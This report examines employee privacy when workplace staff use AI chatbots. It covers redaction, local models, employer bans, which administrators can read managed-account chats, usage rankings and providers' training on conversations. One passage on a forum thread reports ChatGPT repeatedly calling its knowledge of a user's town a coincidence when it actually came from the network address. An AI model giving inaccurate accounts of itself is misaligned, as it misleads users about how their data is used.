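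This works well when the task really is harmless, but text meant for publication can still be confidential beforehand. A press release about a merger is among a company's most sensitive documents until it goes out. A question can also reveal something that the answer does not. If a company's lawyers ask how to contest a particular patent, they disclose that the company may be planning to do so.

In some jobs, it is hard to use a chatbot without entering sensitive data. One interviewee, a primary school teacher, used ChatGPT to write reports on pupils, which necessarily concern identifiable children. Employees who avoid entering anything sensitive also give up many of the uses that save the most time, such as finding faults in the company's own code or condensing a long case file, so they have a reason to make exceptions when they are busy.

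### Redaction

The other interviewees used ChatGPT more widely, but removed sensitive details from their prompts first. One wrote every prompt with dummy text and variables, then put the real ones back into the reply. Two never named their organisation. These precautions relied on people remembering them, and one application developer admitted that she sometimes forgot to take out customers' names.

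Even a perfectly remembered rule about names is not enough. Suppose a personnel officer at a hospital group with 4,000 employees writes: "A physiotherapist at our Harlow clinic, aged 58, is back after cancer treatment and wants to work three days a week. How should I reply?" Suppose also that one employee in ten works at Harlow, one in 40 is a physiotherapist and one in 40 is 58 years old. If these facts are independent of each other, the number of employees one would expect to match all three by chance is

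4,000 × 1/10 × 1/40 × 1/40 = 0.25

There is then only about a one-in-five chance that anybody else fits the description. A colleague would recognise the physiotherapist at once, and a stranger might be able to by checking the clinic's website. The illness and the request for shorter hours reduce the number of possible matches further. The exact figure would differ because real characteristics are not independent, but a few ordinary facts are often enough to identify one person.

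The officer could leave out the clinic and write "a clinician in their fifties" without making the reply any worse. The cancer diagnosis is the most sensitive detail, but it is harder to remove because good advice depends on it. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, cancer counts as a disability from the day of diagnosis, and an employer must make reasonable adjustments for a disabled employee. If the prompt mentions only "an illness", the chatbot may leave this out or get it wrong.

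Software can remove some sensitive details from a prompt. A typical redaction tool looks for text that follows a fixed pattern, such as account numbers and email addresses, and uses a language model or a smaller program to find names and places. It replaces each with a placeholder, such as "Person A", and keeps a list of the originals so that it can restore them in the reply. Lintermans recommends replacing names, addresses and case numbers by hand and describing the situation only in broad terms.

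Chong and colleagues (2024) tested Casper, their browser extension that checks prompts on the user's own device, on 4,000 artificial prompts. It identified personal details with 98.5% accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9%. Real prompts are messier, with misspelt names, tables and half-sentences, so Casper would probably be less accurate on them. Even a tool that found 98.5% of the details would miss about three in a file of 200 names and addresses.

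Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) also measured how removing private details affects the quality of the answers. In *PAPILLON*, a small model on a trusted machine rewrites each question to remove private details, sends the new version to a larger commercial model and uses the response to write the final answer. They tested this on real requests in which people had disclosed personal information. Their best version still passed on 7.5% of the private details, and its answers were as good as the commercial model's own for 85.5% of the requests.

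Even after a tool removes every detail on its list, the remaining text can also make a person recognisable. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models infer facts such as the writer's location, age and income from Reddit users' posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. After a commercial tool anonymised the posts, the models did worse but could still infer a good deal from dialect, habits and passing references. Models have improved greatly since 2023, which has probably made this kind of inference easier.

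Redaction is most useful when the sensitive part is separate from the question, such as a customer's account number in a complaint about a late engineer. It does little for source code, a strategy paper or an unusual life story, because the content itself must stay confidential.

### Running the model on the company's own machines

If a company runs a model on its own hardware, prompts never go to an outside provider, so employees don't have to decide what to remove to keep it from the provider. Some developers publish their models' weights, which companies can download for this purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models under the name gpt-oss. The smaller needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many good laptops have, and the larger runs on a single data centre processor.

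How well a local chatbot protects data depends on what else the company connects to it. If the chatbot searches the web, the search engine receives the query. Some programs that run local models can also send harder questions to a commercial model over the internet, so an employee can't tell from the chat window whether the text has stayed on the company's own computers. If a laptop is stolen, the thief may also be able to read the conversations stored on it.

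Kimbel and colleagues suggest that an organisation might run its own instance of ChatGPT for more control, but note that many could not afford it. Companies that buy their "own instance" usually get a private copy on a cloud company's servers, so another business still handles the data, under a contract. With a truly local model, someone has to install it, keep it secure and replace it when better ones appear. A law firm or a hospital may find this worthwhile, but a five-person company would probably end up with a local model that is weaker than a commercial chatbot and that staff abandon after a week.

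Running the model on the employer's server does not protect an employee whose privacy worry is about the employer. The employer, which also appraises the employee's work, could then keep the prompts instead of another organisation.

### Guidelines

Most of the employees in Kimbel and colleagues' study had to invent their own precautions. One worked for a very large company that gave staff a catalogue of recommendations on sensitive information and on writing good prompts. Two interviewees who taught had received information about using ChatGPT in lessons, but nothing about its security or privacy risks. Kimbel and colleagues want employers to issue clear advice on handling data, privacy settings and redaction tools, and to help staff follow it.

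Leiden University's *Be aware of the risks of using chatbots like ChatGPT* (2024) told staff that whatever they enter ends up outside the organisation, that people at chatbot companies can view it for development purposes, and that a chatbot might use it in an answer to somebody else. This is a sensible warning about free accounts. But the page also said that chatbots train themselves on all new input, which is too sweeping because providers exclude many business accounts from training. Staff who hear that every chatbot is equally risky have no reason to prefer the one their employer has secured.

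Guidance is easier to follow if it specifies which kinds of data employees may enter into which tools. A rule like "Do not enter sensitive data" leaves each employee to decide whether a draft budget is sensitive. A rule like "Customer files may go into the company's Copilot account and nowhere else" avoids that guesswork and gives someone in a hurry a permitted way to do the work.

Rules on AI use can include monitoring of staff. For example, the AI policy that the Dutch municipality of Meierijstad published in the official Gemeenteblad (2025) includes logging of how staff use AI. Employees may see this differently, but it is a safeguard for residents, since Eindhoven could not say what its staff had uploaded before the period it analysed.

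There is little evidence on how far guidelines change behaviour. Simply comparing staff at employers with and without a policy would prove little, because the employers may also differ in other ways, such as size or security spending. The Dutch reports of employees acting against agreements do show that rules do not always prevent such behaviour.

### Bans

A company can ban AI chatbots in a written policy or block them on its network and devices. A block immediately stops the majority of employees, who are careless. After Eindhoven blocked public AI sites, an employee at a work computer could no longer paste a youth care file into ChatGPT out of habit. Because the data was so sensitive and uploads were still going on, a block seems to have been the only responsible first step.

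The usual objection to restricting ChatGPT is that employees will switch to other tools. Kimbel and colleagues argue that restricting it outright is not viable, because there are many alternatives and the efficiency gains are too attractive. Their prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it, and they interviewed only people who were using ChatGPT for work. Lintermans makes the same argument, though a company that sells AI training has an interest in employers allowing AI.

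It is difficult to measure whether a ban reduces exposure or moves it elsewhere, because the employer loses sight of employees who get round the ban. If an employee photographs a document with their own phone and uploads the picture to a personal account, the company records one fewer visit to ChatGPT. The ban appears to have worked, but the data is in an account that the employer cannot inspect or clear, on a device it may not control. Samsung evidently foresaw this, since its memo covered company information on personal devices, where it had no technical means of enforcing the rule.

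Offering an approved tool seems to draw people away from personal accounts, judging by security companies' figures. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking traffic to AI services, tracks which of these services its customers' employees use through its systems. It reported in January 2026 that the share of AI users who used personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation had risen from 25% to 62%. Some people used both. Netskope's customers are not typical employers, because they already pay to control their staff's internet use, and its systems cannot count what employees do on a private phone over a mobile network.

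The figures also do not separate the effect of blocking personal accounts from that of providing better ones. Samsung and Eindhoven both combined a block with an alternative, which Eindhoven provided at once and Samsung some months later. If an employer only blocks accounts, its staff still have long files and faulty code to deal with, and they can still use a chatbot on their phones.

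## What do chatbots record about employees, and can the employer read it?

An employee who keeps every name and figure out of a prompt still sends the provider a lot of other information. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (10 September 2026) lists the device information the company collects: the network address, the browser and its settings, the time of each request, the operating system and the name of the device. The device name alone can identify someone, since many laptops are named after their owner or by an employer's inventory number. OpenAI also records which features people use, what they do with them and which other users they interact with.

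If an employee connects ChatGPT to another service, such as a mailbox, OpenAI treats data from that service as content the employee provided, just like a prompt. An employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account may therefore give OpenAI messages that colleagues and customers wrote.

That policy does not cover the content of managed accounts, which falls under the employer's contract. The employer can also see some of these accounts' metadata. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's notice to people with managed accounts lists sign-in activity, device and session information, and feature usage among the data an administrator may be able to access.

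### Why a chatbot can name a user's town

When ChatGPT names a user's town, it usually gets the location from the user's network address, not from GPS as some Reddit users suspected when it named theirs. Every request includes this address so that the reply can be sent back. Internet companies receive addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to places.

According to OpenAI's undated help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a user's IP address to estimate their country, state or city. Sharing the device's more precise location is optional and off by default. If a user in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may send a search company the query "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI says it passes on the general location but not the IP address or any account information.

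Saved memories, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations, can also reveal the user's town. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco if the user once mentioned being vegan and living there. A connected calendar full of meetings at the same office would also reveal the town.

In the OpenAI forum thread *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, users were puzzled by answers that reflected where they were. One had asked about blankets and got an answer that mentioned their town, which they had never typed. ChatGPT repeatedly answered that this was a coincidence. Another user kept asking until it gave the network address as the explanation. Only the second explanation fits OpenAI's documentation, but users could not have told which was right from the chatbot's answers alone.

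Many employees connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through the company's systems first. OpenAI warns that a VPN may affect the location ChatGPT infers. Someone working at home in Leeds could get lunch suggestions for London because the company's VPN server is there. A mistake like this is fairly good evidence that the chatbot guessed the location from the network and not from GPS.

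### Who can read the chats in a managed account?

In all the main business products, someone in the organisation can obtain the text of employees' chats, at least on some plans. The products differ in who can do this and what they have to do first.

| Product and date of information | Who can obtain the text | What has to happen first | Usage figures for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (November 2026) | A workspace owner, or someone whose access an owner has approved | An owner grants permission to read messages | Yes, including a rank by number of messages |
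| ChatGPT Business (November 2026) | A workspace owner, where the export option is available | The owner exports that member's data | Usage and credits |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot with Purview (undated) | Staff with legal-search or content-viewing roles | The employer assigns the roles | Can be counted from the audit log |
| Gemini app in Google Workspace (June 2026) | A Vault administrator, on editions with Vault | The employer sets up Vault access | Google describes only aggregate reports (May 2025) |
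| Claude Team (undated; usage figures November 2026) | The Primary Owner | The Primary Owner requests an export | Yes, including the most active members |
| Claude Enterprise (November 2026) | The Primary Owner, or software with a compliance key | An export request, or switching on the Compliance API | Yes, including requests and spending |

The people in the second column usually work in IT, security or the legal department. The support worker's manager, whose foul mood she mentioned in her prompt, would normally have to persuade one of them to provide access. The employer's rules, not the software, determine whether that takes a formal investigation or an informal request. In a very small firm, the manager and the workspace owner may be the same person.

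### ChatGPT Enterprise and the change of May 2026

OpenAI's notice for managed accounts tells users, "Your administrator can access and control data in this account". The data may include prompts, uploaded files, ChatGPT's replies and the conversation history, "where enabled by your organization's configuration and applicable law". The notice covers five plans, and not all of them give administrators the same tools.

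ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans have the most powerful tool for collecting records of members' activity. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* (November 2026 version) describes a connection that lets an organisation's own software collect these records, including members' messages. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to collect messages, and ordinary administrators do not get it automatically.

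Employees on these plans can lock a chat with a PIN, but the PIN only controls who can open the chat within ChatGPT. The messages still appear in the compliance logs. OpenAI keeps those logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously, so an employer may still have a copy of a chat that the employee has deleted.

Enterprise owners have had this kind of access for years. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced the first version in July 2024, which covered conversations, uploaded files and saved memories. If ChatGPT saved a memory in a work account that an employee was pregnant, the owner could retrieve both the memory and the chat it came from.

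ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks edits to companies' policies, compared versions of OpenAI's Enterprise Privacy page from 22 and 28 May 2026. The earlier version read, "Within your organization, only end users can view their conversations." Under the later one, workspace administrators could view, access, export and delete them. The new wording does not necessarily mean that employers had just gained access to Enterprise employees' conversations.

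The page's name is misleading, because the January 2026 version covered Business, Healthcare, Edu and Teachers accounts as well as Enterprise, along with OpenAI's service for developers, and had separate questions and answers for different plans (OpenAI, 2026). ConductAtlas does not say which plan the edited sentences were about, but they would have been wrong about Enterprise, where owners could already retrieve conversations. The old text also said that each end user controlled whether their conversations were retained, but according to the January page, the customer had that control on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The edit therefore most likely concerned Business or Teachers.

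OpenAI changed the wording on administrators' control again in July, and ConductAtlas suggested that customers ask OpenAI what the new retention wording meant in practice.

### ChatGPT Business

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* seems to contradict the May text. It says that each user has their own chat history, that other members do not automatically see it, and that administrators cannot read it through usage figures.

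Further down, though, OpenAI says that a workspace owner can select a member and export that person's data, if the option is available. In the August version of the page, OpenAI said that Business workspaces had no data export. OpenAI seems to have claimed the access for administrators in May and given them a documented way to use it between August and November.

The two pages are compatible because they describe different kinds of access. Colleagues in a Business workspace cannot browse each other's chats, and the owner cannot browse them from the dashboard. But an owner with the export option can obtain a member's data. An employee relying on what the help page said in August would now be out of date. Members cannot export their own data from the workspace and have to ask the owner, which they may be reluctant to do.

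### Do Copilot's audit logs contain the prompts?

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Employers oversee it with Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for security and legal compliance. Microsoft has published conflicting descriptions of what Purview's audit log contains. It says on an undated training page that the log has a "Messages" field that shows prompts and responses, but says in course material that auditing "doesn't record the actual user prompts or responses".

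Microsoft's technical reference is more precise because it includes a sample of the field. The sample lists each message as an identification number and a marker for whether it was a prompt or a reply. The field can also flag an attempt to trick Copilot into breaking its rules, but it has no place for the message's text. The audit log therefore records only activity, and the training page is wrong or at least loosely worded.

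The employer can still read the prompts, because Copilot stores them elsewhere. Microsoft says on an undated page about Purview that prompts and responses go into the user's mailbox, where the employer's legal staff can find them with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting electronic evidence. Purview can also display the text next to the audit record for anyone in the "Content Explorer Content Viewer" role group. For chatbots that a company builds itself in Copilot Studio, Microsoft likewise says that the audit log contains only a number for the conversation, and that a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text".

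Even without the text of a chat, the activity log shows who used Copilot, when and in which program, and which files, emails or sites Copilot consulted. If an employee asks Copilot to check "Grievance draft 3.docx" against the staff handbook, the log can show both file names and the time, which is probably enough for a reader to guess that the employee is preparing a grievance. According to Microsoft, auditing is on by default for most organisations and does not affect users, so employees are unlikely to notice it.

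Purview can also scan prompts automatically. One tool looks for harassment, threats, adult content and sensitive information, and another for signs that an employee is leaking data or trying to manipulate the chatbot. Employers have to set up policies for these tools, but Microsoft offers ready-made ones, including one for "unethical behavior" in AI apps. Both tools can replace employees' names with pseudonyms, which limits casual snooping by reviewers but would hardly stop a formal investigation. A remark that a manager is in a foul mood probably wouldn't trigger an alert, though a much angrier remark might.

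### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google's equivalent is Vault, a tool for keeping and searching an organisation's data. In May 2025, Google (2025) described how administrators could use it to search and export conversations from the Gemini app. According to Google's undated help page, *Use Vault to search Gemini app*, the administrator enters up to 5,000 email addresses or picks a department, can also set a date range, and gets a list of prompts with Gemini's replies. The export contains their full text. For context, it also includes whatever the employee wrote in the same conversation in the 12 hours before and after each match, so even a narrow search can return messages the administrator wasn't looking for.

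Since June 2026, employers have also been able to preserve employees' Gemini conversations. According to Google (2026), if an employee deletes a conversation that is under a legal hold, the employee can no longer see it but Vault administrators still can. Android Authority's *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail* reports that administrators can also stop employees from using temporary chats or deleting conversations, for everyone or for particular groups.

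The June change applied to customers with Business Plus, the larger Enterprise editions and several others, and to those who buy Vault separately. It did not apply to Gemini features built into other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail, because Google does not retain those exchanges in the same way. Two employees who ask Gemini for the same email may therefore leave different records, depending on where they type the request.

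### Claude for organisations

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, one person, the Primary Owner, manages the organisation's data. According to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, the Primary Owner can request exports, which may contain members' conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns.

Anthropic's Compliance API for enterprise customers serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says that only the Primary Owner can switch it on, and that administrators below the rank of Owner cannot see the page with the setting. Once it is on, approved software can fetch every chat in the organisation without first specifying employees, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*.

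When an employee deletes a Claude chat, the effect is different from deleting a Gemini chat under a legal hold. The interface still lists the Claude chat and when it was deleted, but no longer returns its title, messages or files. This protects the employee well if the employer has not already collected the chat. However, Anthropic recommends that customers who export chats keep fetching new or changed ones, so an employer that follows this advice may have copied the chat before it was deleted.

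Claude Enterprise also has an audit log. Anthropic says on an undated help page that the log records events such as signing in, uploading a file or starting a conversation, sometimes with the network address and a device number, but not the titles or content of chats. According to the list of events on the same page, however, the log does record the new name when somebody renames a conversation, so an employee who renames a chat "Questions about leaving" may put those words in the log.

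Other companies sell software that reads Claude conversations through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of these products. Nightfall AI's product looks for personal data, health data, passwords and source code in chats and uploaded files, then alerts an administrator and notifies the user. Harmonic Security's breaks down the organisation's AI use by team, department and location. Software like this may check every prompt in an organisation even if no person has ever opened one.

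### Counting and ranking

Employers can find out how much an employee uses a chatbot much more easily than what the employee types. On ChatGPT Enterprise, owners, administrators and anyone with an "analytics viewer" role can see usage figures and download a report, which contains no message text. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the report's columns include each person's name and email address, the number of messages they sent, the first and last day they were active in the period, and their rank in the organisation by number of messages.

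The same service sorts conversations by topic and by type of task, such as writing or coding. This "task insights" feature is on by default, except for organisations that keep their data in the EU. It shows only totals, and groups of fewer than ten people do not get their own row in the breakdown by department. Nobody can use it to look up which tasks a particular person gave to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's systems still have to process the conversations to sort them.

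The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes lists of the members with the most chats, and a leaderboard that ranks users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by how much code they produce with it. A separate report shows each person's requests and estimated spending. Since July 2026, employees on Enterprise plans that charge by use have been able to see their own figures unless their organisation turns this off.

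Message counts are a poor measure of work. An accountant who gets a usable answer from one careful prompt sends fewer messages than a colleague who needs twenty attempts. The colleague ranks higher by message count, so managers who treat a high rank as a sign of skill will reward the wrong person. A manager who dislikes AI could read the same ranking as a list of people who cannot do their own work.

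### Personal accounts on work devices

None of these administrator tools gives an employer access to a personal account, but the employer can monitor the device it is used on. For instance, on Windows computers that the employer has connected to Purview, Purview can warn or block employees who try to share sensitive information with an AI website. Microsoft gives the example of someone pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT. Purview can also log the use of outside chatbots through the network or the browser. This logging is off until the customer enables it, and Microsoft charges for it by the number of records.

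The employer can also limit which accounts employees open at work. Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can stop people from switching between their work and personal accounts in the same browser or app, and OpenAI offers them a network control that restricts logins to approved workspaces. These controls are meant to keep company data in managed accounts, but they also mean that an employee with a private question has to use another device or ask it where the employer can see it.

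Using a work email address for a chatbot account reduces privacy even on a phone at home. Under its September 2026 policy, OpenAI may tell an employer that someone has created an account with a work email address and share details such as the address, for example so that the employer can add the person to its business account. This does not in itself disclose any chats, but the employer may gain access to them if it later claims its email domain.

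Private questions are therefore safest in a personal account with a personal email address, on a device and connection that the employer does not control. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) quotes Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who says people using a machine issued by their workplace "should expect that there's some type of monitoring". For confidential work data, the advice is instead to use an account, device and connection that the employer controls.

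### What are employers known to do?

Few published cases show an employer reading what staff typed into a chatbot. In the clearest one, the municipality of Eindhoven checked what its staff had uploaded to public AI sites. It was looking for leaked personal data, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it used the results to judge anyone's work. As of September 2026, Illingworth knew of no proven case of an employee being disciplined over chats in a company AI tool.

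Some employers want to read more. In *Urgent*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the lack of an export for ChatGPT Team (now ChatGPT Business), one customer wrote, "We need to audit what our users are doing in the tool". Another planned to cancel over this and said they were copying hundreds of conversations into their own database by hand. These are anonymous posts from people with a complaint, so they show that the demand exists but not how common it is.

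Cases of employers looking at how much employees use chatbots are easier to find. In June 2026, OpenAI quoted Ryan Oksenhorn, co-founder of the drone delivery company Zipline, who had asked it for analytics to "find and train-up folks who haven't adopted Codex", OpenAI's programming tool. Here the employer used figures about individuals, though for training rather than punishment.

Others have gone further and judged staff on whether they use AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that it would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had dismissed engineers who had not started using AI coding tools when told to and had no good reason. Neither needed to read employees' prompts to do this. Employees who worry only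 about the contents of their chats may be overlooking usage figures, which employers have discussed more openly.

### Employers' reasons and employees' objections

Employers want these records mainly for security, legal duties and cost control. When OpenAI launched its compliance tools in 2024, it said they would help customers find and delete sensitive data, prepare for lawsuits and comply with rules such as those of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. A broker that must keep records of its business communications cannot easily exempt those its staff draft with a chatbot. Cost matters more now that employees use chatbots for longer and more expensive tasks. The Star's *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) reports that administrators can now see each person's usage, identify the heaviest users and set limits.

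These are good reasons, but none requires a manager to read ordinary conversations. An employer can control costs by tracking how much each person or team spends, without seeing what they asked. Software can look for account numbers and alert somebody only when it finds one. A legal archive can stay unread until there is a lawsuit. But an archive collected for a regulator also contains everything else that people typed, and employees have to trust that nobody will open it for another purpose.

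Employees object to this. In the forum thread about exports, one person replied to the customers who wanted to audit their staff, "You don't have the right to look into your users data." Another compared chats to emails, which they said an employer may not read without a strong reason. The law is more complicated than either reply suggests. Feelings are strong because many people use a chatbot to think aloud, and type half-formed ideas or admissions of ignorance that they would never send to a colleague.

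Bussewitz describes a case in which a college administrator read such material, although it did not involve a chatbot. Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at the college, discovered that the administrator was reading her students' essays and her comments on them through the college's teaching software. Some of the essays were about abuse and eating disorders. A colleague printed out the comments and criticised her casual tone. A few months later the college did not renew her contract, and she does not know exactly why. She said the experience made her "quite paranoid".

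Secrecy makes the objections stronger. Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society, a research institute, told Bussewitz that common office programs contain tracking features that are not always on, and that employees can find it hard to tell whether they are. Chatbots raise the same problem. An employee can learn from the provider's help page what an administrator could do, but only the employer can say whether it has switched on the compliance interface or set up alerts, and who has permission to read the results.

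### Does monitoring change how people use chatbots?

No published experiment appears to have tested what employees do when they learn that their employer can read their prompts. The closest is *Barriers to AI Adoption*, in which workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. Letting an employer read the prompts could have a stronger effect, because people's questions reveal what they don't know.

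Monitoring might also increase recorded AI use. The workers in that experiment had reason to hide their reliance on AI, but employees at a company that asks about AI use in performance reviews have reason to show as much of it as possible. Some might send pointless prompts to move up the ranking, as people do with other targets that are easy to inflate. Monitoring could therefore change recorded use in either direction without improving the work.

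Evidence on secret use is also inconclusive. The Melbourne survey found that many employees hid their use of AI, but did not establish whether monitoring was the reason. One Argonne employee was glad that the laboratory's chatbot stored no history, but the researchers did not compare his behaviour with that of someone whose chats the laboratory kept.

A large employer could test how staff react to learning who can read their chats, and under what conditions, by telling some randomly chosen departments first and the others later. Comparing the two groups' logs would show whether people who had been told asked fewer questions or avoided certain subjects. The logs would not capture chatbot use on personal phones, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey, preferably run by someone staff trust more than the people who keep the logs.

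## Do AI companies train on work conversations, and can a model repeat them?

Besides the concern that an employer could read an employee's chat logs, there is a fear that the text will be used to train the chatbot, which could then repeat it to a stranger.

The type of account mainly determines whether the provider may train on a conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns a setting off, and none of them trains on conversations from managed accounts by default. Microsoft used to train on personal conversations too, but says it does not in its newest Copilot app.

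| Product and date of information | Does the provider train on conversations by default? | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (undated) | Yes | The user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (August 2025) | Yes | The user turns off "Help improve Claude" |
| Gemini app, personal accounts (October 2026) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | The user turns off "Keep activity" |
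| Copilot, older personal app (undated) | Yes, except in some countries | The user turns off "Training on conversation activity" |
| Copilot, new personal app (since August 2026) | No, for foundation models | No setting for users |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare (undated) | No | The organisation opts in |
| Claude Team and Enterprise (undated) | No | The organisation opts in, or a member sends feedback |
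| Gemini in Google Workspace (October 2026) | No | The customer gives permission |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot for organisations (undated) | No, for foundation models | No setting for users |

### Personal accounts

Paying more for a plan doesn't necessarily change its training terms. ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max are expensive plans for heavy users, but they are still personal plans, so an employee who buys one for office work gets the same default training setting as someone on the free version.

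According to OpenAI's undated help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users who turn training off keep their chat history. Voice mode and the working environments in Codex have their own settings, and if a user isn't signed in, the choice applies to one browser only. Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on personal-account sessions in its trusted-access programmes for more sensitive work, such as Daybreak, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to leave new conversations out of training once a user has opted out, but makes no such promise about earlier ones.

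Until late summer 2025, Anthropic trained on personal conversations only if users had opted in. Users now have to opt out, as Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The setting is in Claude's privacy menu (MacRumors, *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats*, 2025). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the chats used for training as ones that "you choose to allow us to use", which slightly overstates the choice, because existing users saw a pop-up with the switch already on.

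Whatever the setting, Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models its safety team uses. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but not text that the user copies from them into the chat.

Google ties training to chat history. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning off "Keep activity" stops Google from training on future chats, but it also removes those chats from the user's history and disconnects Gemini from the user's documents and email in Google Workspace. Someone who wants to resume a long piece of work later must therefore accept training or paste everything in again, as ChatGPT users once had to. Google doesn't train on temporary chats, but no Gemini setting stops it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

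Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) announced training on personal Copilot data, but excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice". Microsoft seems to have since ended that exclusion, because its questions and answers on the older Copilot app no longer list the area among the excluded places. Those places include Brazil, South Korea and most of China.

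Microsoft says it does not use prompts, responses or files from the new app, available since 18 August 2026, to train foundation models, the large general models that chatbots run on. The app's Microsoft privacy controls therefore include no training switch. Microsoft does use the conversations in other ways. For example, people without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see ads in Copilot, and if they allow personalised ads, Microsoft may choose those ads based partly on their chat history.

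The best comparison of the companies' terms is now partly out of date because of these changes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and the policies did not rule out training on uploaded files or on sensitive details such as health information. The study uses the word "appear" because the policies often lacked essential information. Its finding still fits the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not those of Microsoft's new app.

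### Managed accounts and the feedback button

In a managed account, the employer decides whether work conversations can be used for training. OpenAI's business agreement bars the company from using a customer's content to develop or improve its services "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". The customer is the organisation, so an employee cannot veto its decision.

OpenAI doesn't train on business accounts by default, but an administrator can opt in to training, so an employee who relies on the default may not know that their employer has changed it. In its notice for managed accounts, OpenAI gives no setting where employees could check this, and tells them to ask the administrator for a copy of the agreement and policies. There are no public figures on how many organisations have opted in.

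Anthropic's business customers can opt in to model training through its Development Partner Program. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists Claude Code sessions under that program as training data.

An employee can also create an exception by rating a reply. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a member of a Team or Enterprise plan gives a reply a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it, after separating it from the member's and the organisation's IDs. If the support worker clicked thumbs down because the draft reply was too long, Anthropic would also receive the customer's name and account number. An owner of the plan can remove the rating buttons.

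The effect of rating a response depends on the product and the type of account. On a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation that a user rates, even if the user has opted out of training. On a personal Gemini account with "Keep activity" off, Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google says it does not use feedback from Workspace to train the generative models behind that service. Few people will remember which rule applies, so it is safest to rate only conversations that contain nothing confidential.

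### How a pasted passage could reach a stranger

Suppose an employee pastes a memo about closing a factory into a personal chatbot account with training turned on. A stranger could read the memo in a chatbot's answer only if the provider selected the conversation for training, its filters didn't remove the memo, the model memorised it, and somebody then got the model to repeat it.

Outsiders know least about the selection step, because providers do not publish what share of eligible conversations they train on. An employee can prevent selection by using an account whose conversations are excluded from training, or by opting out before pasting the memo.

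Providers then filter what they have selected. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating chats from the user's identity and using tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". For its older Copilot app, Microsoft says it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and blurs faces in images. These filters are mostly designed for personal data. They might catch the customer's account number in the support worker's prompt, but they could miss a plan to close a factory, which may contain nothing that looks like personal data.

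In the most common form of training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. A single memo among billions of documents changes the weights very slightly. Most of what the model learns from it is general, such as how managers phrase bad news. If the provider uses the conversation only to learn which kinds of reply people prefer, the model may never be trained to produce the memo's text.

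Memorisation happens when training makes a passage so likely that the model can reproduce it. Repetition is the most important factor for work data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Providers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

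Removing exact copies may not be enough, though. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that slightly altered copies can contribute nearly as much to memorisation as exact ones. The text that many office workers paste with small changes is usually a contract template or an email footer, which is rarely secret. The memo is more exposed if 200 managers each ask a chatbot to explain it.

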